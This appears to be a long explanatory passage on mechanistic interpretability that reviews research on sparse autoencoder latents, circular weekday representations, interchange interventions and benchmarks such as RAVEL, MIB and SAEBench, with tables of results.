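The researchers trained a linear probe to read this point from the activation at the day's name. They then replaced the point for Monday with the point for Thursday and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. A model that uses the circle should then answer "Saturday". In early layers of both models, such swaps shifted the preferred answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt about the new day. The circle alone carried nearly all the information about the day that the model needed.

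In Mistral, the plane found by clustering latents worked almost as well as the one fitted with labels. It also carried over better between layers. A probe fitted in that plane at layer 8 still worked at layer 6, where the ordinary layer 8 probe had no effect. So the dictionary preserved the circle, although no single latent represented it.

### Reading the circle and doing the sum

These interventions show that the models read the day from a circle, but not that they add days by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model, adds using ordinary numbers. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

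The evidence comes from interchange interventions at layer 18. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into an addition problem produced the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. A circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. This timing is compatible with the earlier experiments, which changed the day at the start of the calculation, but Mistral may do the sum differently.

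Researchers also disagree about whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's activation toward Sunday and "very late" shifts it toward Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

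When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output stayed nearly constant near each day and changed quickly in between. This suggests seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days of the week are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour.

### Why an SAE splits a circle

Suppose a concept can take any position θ on a circle of radius 1. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, describe it exactly. But a latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs four latents to do this, pointing right, left, up and down, with two active at most positions. The sparsity penalty is then 2λ. Alternatively, n latents can be spaced evenly around the circle with only the nearest one active. The penalty is then λ, and the average squared error is

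½ · (1 − sin(2π/n) / (2π/n))

This is 0.064 for 7 latents, 0.017 for 14 and 0.004 for 28, so 7 latents have a lower loss than the exact solution if λ is above 0.064, and 28 latents do if λ is above 0.004. A dictionary with more latents available for the circle will divide it into more pieces.

If the model represents the days of the week as seven discrete states, a dictionary with one latent per day loses little information. The labels would all be correct, but they would not show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday. For a continuous concept, the dictionary's width and sparsity would determine the boundaries between latents.

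### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 and studied concepts including years, temperatures, colours and days. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle or a bent sheet, on which a concept's activations lie. An SAE could capture it compactly, by using the same few latents for every position on it, or tile it with latents that each cover a small region.

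The SAEs did something in between, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Adding latents one at a time kept improving the reconstruction of a manifold even after the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the concept was spread over many partly redundant latents. When the concept was calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others tracked the decade. All the SAEs they analysed explained more than 85% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still spread a concept over many latents.

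This could explain two other problems with dictionaries. Two training runs could divide the same curve among their latents differently and so appear inconsistent, and steering with one latent could push an activation off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues propose these explanations but didn't test how much of the known instability comes from curves.

Latents that cover one manifold can still be grouped afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping them, using three concepts with three latents each. Similarity between decoder directions, which the weekday study had used for clustering, failed to separate the concepts. Statistics on which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. With these, Bhalla and colleagues recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text. However, the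 grouping is unreliable when latents respond to several things.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

A block-sparse dictionary builds the grouping into training. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes it, each concept g has a small set of directions D_g and a list of coordinates z_g, in place of one direction and one strength:

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks

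The encoder keeps the blocks whose coordinate vectors have the largest norms, and the coordinates in an active block can be positive, negative or zero. A block with two directions can therefore reconstruct any point on the circle exactly, while the sparsity rule counts it as one active unit.

That makes a block count hard to compare with an ordinary L0. Fifty active four-dimensional blocks use 200 numbers, so they should reconstruct better than 50 latents whether or not the model uses manifolds. Block size can also distort the result, since a block that is too large has room for unrelated concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses this with a penalty that lets each block use fewer dimensions than it has, and proves that, under its assumptions, the best solution recovers a feature's whole subspace.

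Much of the early testing was on other kinds of model. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which introduced the design, compared 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, a vision model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in models that control robots, blocks captured curved features better than ordinary latents did. Neither result establishes that blocks match the concepts in a language model like Gemma.

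### Information from earlier tokens

A standard SAE encodes each token's activation separately, although much of what a text establishes, such as its topic, applies to many tokens. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly earlier text affects the weekday circle. Across excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then put each of the seven days at the end of every excerpt and subtracted the excerpt's average, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from earlier text shifting all seven days in the same way. A latent that reads along the direction for Wednesday would pick up that shift too.

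Information that accumulates over a text may also need several dimensions. Engels and colleagues cite work by Shai and others on a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial process with hidden states. The transformer represented next-token probabilities as positions in a fractal pattern, which a single direction could not represent. In a larger model, Qwen3.5 9B, the best evidence is the earlier experiment on backtracking without signal words, where averaging over chunks of text worked far better than reading single tokens.

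### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues found that how often a particular chemical element, city, animal or food appeared in text predicted whether an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had a latent for it. The theory that Peng and colleagues tested on embedding models likewise implies that rare concepts are the last to get latents. One limit is the amount of training text. Each Gemma Scope dictionary trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so a concept present on one token in a billion would have appeared only 4 to 16 times.

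Rare concepts also compete for latents with finer divisions of common ones. Suppose a continuous circle, such as the hues of colour, is active on one token in a thousand. Representing it with 14 latents instead of 7 reduces the squared error by 0.048 on those tokens, or about 0.000007 per token of text for each added latent. If a separate concept of the same strength appears on one token in a million, a latent for it would reduce the error by at most 0.000001 per token. Dividing the hues again therefore lowers the loss more, even if someone studying the model would much rather have the missing concept.

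FVU can't reveal that a dictionary lacks rare concepts. If a concept appears on one token in a million, leaving it out adds only about one millionth to FVU, even if the concept accounts for all of the activation's variance on that token. A dictionary could lack 10,000 such concepts and lose only about 1% of the variance.

Nobody knows how many concepts the released dictionaries lack. Wider dictionaries contain some that narrower ones miss, but comparing them can't reveal concepts missing from both. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem measuring how much SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs to find rare concepts, which requires deciding in advance where to look.

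## Do learned features match variables that the model computes with?

A latent can fit its label exactly and still play no part in what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found an example in a small transformer that writes arithmetic expressions with the operator first. The model has to track how many more expressions it needs to write these correctly, and more than 99% of its output was valid. One SAE latent was active exactly when one more expression was needed. Menon and colleagues fixed this latent at zero, its maximum or minus its maximum while the model completed unfinished sequences. In all the examples they list, the model still wrote the right number of expressions, whether that was one, two, four or eight.

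The model must compute something like this count, but it evidently doesn't read it from that latent. The difference matters when monitoring a model. A forum comment, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features...*, describes a hypothetical latent that seems to represent strategic deception in text about two board games. If the model uses a broader "power dynamics" variable, and the deceptive examples happened to cluster in one direction, a monitor built on the latent would miss deception elsewhere.

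### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a complicated system does, and it gives researchers a way to test for internal variables. They write an algorithm for a task and specify which part of the model's activation should hold each variable. They then run the algorithm on one input, but with one variable set to the value it would have on a second input, and make the same swap inside the model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the model and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

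Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, explain this with the carry digit in addition. Their algorithm is roughly

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

tens in the answer = carry + first number's tens + second number's tens

ones in the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

The carry is 1 in 17 + 25 = 42 and 0 in 30 + 47 = 77. If the algorithm works on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, it gets 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 tens and 2 ones, or 32. So if part of the activation holds the carry, copying that part from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. A swap that just damaged the model would rarely produce 32, and a swap that copied the whole second problem would produce 77.

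To test a dictionary this way, researchers encode the activations from both inputs, replace the first input's values for the chosen latents with the second's, and decode the result. Unlike steering, this test uses only values that the latents take on real text, and the algorithm predicts a specific answer.

The test is uninformative unless researchers limit what counts as a "part" of an activation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may apply any invertible function to activations before making the swap, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The paper reported a match with 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task, because the transformation was in effect doing the computation. Most researchers therefore allow only linear maps, at the risk of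 missing variables that a model stores in some other way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found such a variable in a pretrained large language model. An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, but it is trained before anyone specifies the algorithm, so nobody can tune it to fit.

### A city's continent, but not its language

The carry example checks that a swap changes what it should. A swap should also leave everything else alone, and Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset to test both. A typical prompt is "Paris is in the continent of". Copying the part of the activation that holds the continent from a text about Tokyo should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". The two scores are

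Cause = share of swaps that change the target attribute to the second city's value

Iso = share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the question is about another attribute

and their average is the Disentangle score. Copying the whole activation tends to give a high Cause and a low Iso. Doing nothing gives a Cause of 0 and, on questions the model already answers correctly, an Iso of 1. An average of 50% is therefore no achievement.

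Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the right part of the activation in Llama 2 7B, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. One was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it from examples. DAS starts with a few random directions at right angles to each other. It swaps the activation along those directions for many pairs of inputs, then adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely. The model's own weights never change. With a single direction v of length 1, a swap from activation x₂ into activation x₁ gives

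x_new = x₁ + (v · x₂ − v · x₁) · v

Plain DAS trains only for Cause. A multi-task version trains for Iso as well.

| Method | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |

The SAE did slightly worse than doing nothing, but it was a weak SAE, trained on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Huang and colleagues also chose its latents with a linear classifier, which finds latents that correlate with an attribute whether or not the model uses them. Unlike the other methods, the SAE also lost some of the activation in reconstruction.

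Some of the difficulty probably comes from Llama itself. All five supervised methods did poorly at separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, despite their different training objectives. If the model has no separate variables for two attributes, a faithful dictionary shouldn't have separate latents for them.

### Latents compared with plain coordinates

Mueller and colleagues gave SAEs a fairer test, using the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. They chose latents by training a mask (a yes-or-no choice for each latent) directly on interchange interventions. They trained masks the same way on principal components and on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. For comparison, they also tested DAS and swapping the whole vector.

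The tasks included addition, three city attributes from RAVEL, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For multiple choice, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Two questions with different letters can separate these variables. Suppose the first question has options A to D, and the second has options K to N with the right answer in second place. Copying the position from the second question into the model's run on the first should make it answer B, the first question's second option, while copying the letter instead should make it answer L.

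The table shows selected results as interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer-position rows are for simple questions about an object's colour.

| Variable and model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
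| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| City's continent, Gemma 2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country, Gemma 2 2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carry digit, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry digit, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

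Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons, and their full results support this. Averaged over layers, the latents scored lower than the neurons in all 16 combinations of task, model and variable that have scores for both. In the best layer, the latents scored one point higher in three combinations and lower in the other 13.

This is a poor result for dictionaries, because the coordinates of the residual stream are supposed to be arbitrary. The mask raises the coordinates' score somewhat, because it can select many of them at once and so capture much of a direction that no single coordinate matches. But it can also select many latents, so even a high score for SAE latents wouldn't show that a single latent encodes the variable.

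DAS learned its directions for the variable being tested, so its results show what is possible rather than what an unsupervised method should be expected to achieve. Still, it found the answer position with over 90% accuracy in both models, so both contain something close to a linear variable that the dictionaries don't isolate well. Part of that variable may lie in the reconstruction error, which no choice of latents can capture.

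Every method, however, did badly on the carry digit. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. The first explanation fits the circuit-tracing work on addition, which found lookup tables and parallel paths. Researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether the proposed algorithm is wrong or they looked in the wrong place.

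The benchmark also tests only variables that people have already thought of. An SAE might have good latents for other variables, and finding those is much of the reason for training one.

### Can a swap work for the wrong reason?

DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted answer, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that it can find one the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

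hidden units: (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ would affect the output but is always zero. If we swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, even though h₃ hasn't changed, because the swap used the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

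Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John gives some milk to somebody. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They used DAS to find a direction, in the neuron activations of one feed-forward block, for whether the repeated name comes first or second. This direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's preference for the right name and for the wrong one. Replacing all of the block's neuron activations should have done at least as much, but it widened the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%.

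A similar removal weakened the effect of a direction in the residual stream much less. Swapping along this direction made the model choose the wrong name on 74.8% of prompts before the removal and 63.1% after it. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and the RAVEL and *MIB* tests of DAS described above both used the residual stream.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked on DAS, argue that these directions reflect how a network's representations are really arranged, and that the check for illusions also rejects good directions. In the toy network, for example, removing the ignored part of h₃'s own direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this new direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

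That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the swap give 5 again, so h₃ passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its rescaled swap also gives 5. With or without rescaling, the check doesn't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that these labels are artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the two directions. The objection therefore rests on the evidence from real models.

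For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues point out that the suspicious direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they would count as finding nothing. They add that the gap measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the model's behaviour doesn't change. GPT-2's actual gap is much larger than in that example, though. The model typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and closing 46.7% of the gap would reduce that to about six times. So the direction has a real effect, but anyone who required high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected it.

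Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for factual recall, after training each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way will overfit, and recommend training on many examples and testing on others. If researchers do this and also check that swapping the whole component works, a high score in the residual stream is fairly good evidence that the model uses the direction.

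### One translation latent out of 22

Most work on individual Gemma latents uses ablation and steering instead of interchange interventions. Many plausible latents fail even these easier tests. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that start a translation in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. A latent had to be strongly active at the relevant point in more than 60% of cases, and ablating it had to push the model's activations in a consistent direction. It had to meet both conditions in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. In each model, 22 latents passed.

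Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each latent or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt, and had the model translate 862 other sentences. If a latent starts translation, doubling it should improve the translations and setting it to zero should make them worse. The table shows the range of changes in COMET, an automatic score for translation quality, across the four settings for five of the latents. The unedited models scored between 62 and 78.

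| Latent | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, no. 5717 | +2.3 to +5.2 | −5.9 to −0.5 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, no. 348 | −19.7 to −2.0 | −12.1 to +3.0 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, no. 2456 | +0.6 to +2.2 | −4.2 to −3.3 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, no. 273 | −6.4 to −1.4 | −19.7 to −10.5 |
| Gemma 3, layer 19, no. 383 | +0.1 to +1.3 | −2.2 to −0.9 |

One latent in each model clearly behaved as expected. Nguyen and colleagues tested these two latents in 23 settings that covered six languages, and some settings involved no English. In every setting, doubling latent 5717 improved Gemma 2's translations by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it made them worse. Doubling and removing Gemma 3's latent 2456 had the same effects in every setting except translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic prompt.

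The result is clearer for Gemma 2 than for Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, six other latents, including number 383, also had the expected sign in all eight measurements, though their effects were smaller. Among the remaining latents, number 273 has a large influence on translation but does not act as a switch for it. Removing it did great damage and doubling it did some damage, so translation seems to depend on its staying near its normal value.

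The strict search for recurring, consistent latents was therefore a poor guide to what those latents do. Even the two successful latents have only been shown to influence whether the model translates, and nobody has checked whether their values alone determine it.

### The roles of variables in code

Programmers use variables in a few recurring roles. A "stepper" moves through a predictable sequence, a "gatherer" accumulates values, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that automatically label eleven such roles and applied the rules to 126,926 files of code. They then tested whether three Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B represent the roles.

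The first test measured how well a predictor could distinguish variables with a given role from similar variables without it. The second measured how well it could rank original programs above versions edited to remove the role. In both tests, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each range covers the scores for the five models.

| Predictor | Similar variables | Edited programs |
|---|---|---|
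| Linear probe on the activation | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| Linear probe on 64 latents | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| One latent | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |

A classifier that used only the characters of the code scored 0.750 on the edited programs. Single latents scored lower, and sets of 64 latents at best scored about the same. The activations contain information about what a variable does, but the reconstruction loses a good part of it, and individual latents mostly reflect the surface text of the code.

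Vasson and colleagues then removed a latent's direction from the Gemma models' weights, as Ferrando and colleagues did for refusals, and had the models write short programs. They counted how often a role in the original program was missing from the new one, and how often the new program also passed its tests.

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
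| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

Among programs that passed their tests, removing the chosen directions did not clearly change variable roles more often than removing random ones. The first column overstates control over roles because an edit that ruins a program also removes its roles, and in most cases the role disappeared from a program that didn't work. For gatherer latents in Gemma 3 4B, only 4 of 30 pairs of programs were free of syntax errors both before and after the edit.

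Adding a latent's direction was less destructive but also less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, it produced a missing role in at most 19% of eligible programs. It did make some typical syntax more common, such as the "range" calls that often accompany steppers. These latents may therefore influence coding habits that go with a role without representing the role itself.

### Reading a latent's effects from the weights

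All of these tests start from text on which a latent fires, so the researchers' choice of text affects the results and could mislead them. The forum comment on model features and SAE features describes a hypothetical model that never saw Wikipedia in training, and an SAE trained on that model's activations on Wikipedia pages. The SAE might well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style because it helps compress those activations, even though the model would have had no reason to set aside a direction for it. Its author wants evidence from the model's weights that a latent's direction is special.

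Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a latent's function in the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They make three comparisons:

- The latent's encoder direction with the model's vector for each input token, to predict which tokens activate the latent.
- Its decoder direction with the weights that produce each output token, to predict which tokens it makes more likely.
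- Its decoder direction with the next layer's attention weights, to predict whether it changes where a token looks for information or how much attention that token attracts.

Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the ten tokens it matches best are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens. By the output comparison, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify. This is weak evidence of how many latents are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs at the median for one layer. Half of that layer's latents pass each cut-off, so the share passing all three could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and would be 12.5% if the measures were independent.

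The differences between layers are more informative. In Gemma 2, semantic latents are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle layers. In Llama, latents in early layers mostly match input tokens, while those in late layers mostly match output tokens. So of two latents with the same label, one could detect a word in the input while the other makes the model output that word.

Liu and Deng checked their predictions by ablation. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they removed 100 semantic latents in each of several layers. For comparison, they also removed non-semantic latents of similar size that were active at the same token. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect on its predicted token in 88% to 100% of pairs. For latents identified from the weights as important for directing attention, the median effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of their comparison latents.

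Each test used the text that activated the latent most, so the effects on ordinary text are probably smaller. The result for output tokens is also less surprising than it looks, especially in late layers, because a direction that lines up with the weights for "freezer" will promote "freezer" whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

The attention results show, as labels can't, that some latents strongly affect where the next layer attends despite matching no recognisable group of tokens. In Gemma, non-semantic latents tended to play a larger part in attention than semantic ones. These latents contrast with Menon and colleagues' latent, which was easy to describe but not influential.

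### What each kind of test can establish

A latent could be describable, influential or an internal variable, and no single test covers all three.

| Test | Describable | Influential | Internal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the latent's activity with labelled text | Yes | No | No |
| Compare its directions with the model's weights | Partly, as a list of tokens | Only as a prediction | No |
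| Ablate it or steer with it | No | Yes, if the output still works and changes as the label predicts | No |
| Swap its value between inputs and check the target answer | No | Yes | No, since it may hold other variables too |
| Also check that other answers stay the same, on new examples | No | Yes | Yes, for the proposed algorithm and the inputs tested |

Only the last row supports the strongest claim, and public dictionaries have done no better there than plain coordinates. Among individual latents, the translation latent in Gemma 2 is a good candidate for a stricter test. Researchers could copy the latent's value from a prompt that asks for an English translation into one that asks for a summary of a Chinese sentence. If the latent holds the choice of task, Gemma should translate the sentence. Swapping the value between two translation prompts with different target languages should not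 change the language of the answer.

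## Would random directions pass the same tests?

A dictionary's score is evidence about a language model only if a dictionary that had learned nothing about the model would score lower. Some researchers have checked this by training SAEs on models with random weights, and others by freezing half of an SAE at random values while training the other half. Several popular scores changed surprisingly little. But an SAE with entirely random weights does worse than a trained one on every test, so the scores do measure something, though it is hard to work out what.

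### What SAEBench measures

Many comparisons of SAE designs use SAEBench, a suite of eight tests whose results Neuronpedia hosts. Earlier sections covered four of them: the effect of reconstruction on the model's loss, automated labelling, feature absorption and RAVEL. A fifth, sparse probing, tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in French. For each task, it picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between the "yes" and "no" texts, then trains a linear probe on those latents alone.

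Two more tests adapt the SHIFT procedure for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a profession from biased data, for example from biographies in which every doctor is a man. Researchers ablate the latents most associated with gender and calculate

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

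Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses several classes at once. If ablating the latents for doctors lowers the doctor probe's accuracy by 10 points and the other professions' probes' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is the difference, 0.08. The eighth test, which measures unlearning, holds latents for dangerous biology at negative values and checks whether the model gets worse at questions on that subject but not on others.

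SAEBench includes some reference scores. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, sparse probes on plain coordinates of the residual stream had an accuracy of about 0.65, and a supervised method scored 0.87 on RAVEL. Neither figure shows what a random dictionary would score.

### Dictionaries for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. One was the model before any training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, except that one version kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

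In the largest model, labels for the random versions scored about as well as labels for the trained version, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. The random versions did worse in the smallest models. Each labelling result comes from only 100 latents, so the test could miss modest differences. Still, labels for all these models scored clearly higher than labels for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, which scored close to chance.

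The control suggests where the high scores come from. Even in a random network, the word "papers" starts from the same vector every time, and the layers don't destroy that information. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can still find those directions. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps kept the sparse structure in their inputs and could add to it. They leave open whether keeping or adding sparse structure matters more in a transformer.

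One latent from layer 20 of a randomised model fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". It is a reliable detector of a token, and a label naming the token would deserve a high score, but the network has learned nothing about any of the three. To measure how far latents depend on particular tokens, the team calculated

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of a latent's activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token t. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random ones it stayed low. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. In the random versions, the more varied a latent's tokens were, the worse its label tended to be.

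So the trained models do contain something extra that the average label score misses. The average can also miss large differences in reconstruction quality. An SAE for Pythia 1B with very few latents, only four of them active at a time, reconstructed activations much worse than the standard SAE, yet its labels scored about the same.

### Recovering planted features

With artificial data, researchers know the true directions and can check whether an SAE finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions that were active independently of one another. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

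The triangle of three directions from the first section shows how a dictionary can reconstruct well without recovering any of the planted features. The directions sum to zero, so d₁ = −d₂ − d₃. Suppose a dictionary has the three opposite directions, −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃, and its encoder doubles each dot product before applying ReLU. For the input d₁, the doubled dot products are −2, 1 and 1. ReLU sets the first to zero, so the decoder returns −d₂ − d₃, which equals d₁. The dictionary reconstructs each planted feature exactly when that feature occurs alone, using two active latents instead of one, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of the three.

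*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses more realistic artificial data. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features are far more common than others. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The main score pairs latents with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. No design was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite reconstructing the data poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active latents one after another, reconstructed it well without learning the true features.

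They call this a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails on data built from linear features is very unlikely to work on a real model. The argument depends on the artificial data being no harder than real data. They estimate that the artificial features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If Gemma has far fewer features, they could overlap less and so be easier to separate.

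The results also depend heavily on how researchers train the SAEs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same dataset, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. With 100 active latents, the average true feature had a similarity of 0.83 with its closest latent in the TopK dictionary but only 0.38 in the Matryoshka one. They used a different score and carried over the settings from their first experiment, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Still, the 9% recovery rate applies to particular SAEs on particular data and isn't an estimate for Gemma Scope.

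### Freezing half of the dictionary

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the decoder learns normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

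Their abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labelling, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The detailed results are less even. These are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
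| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

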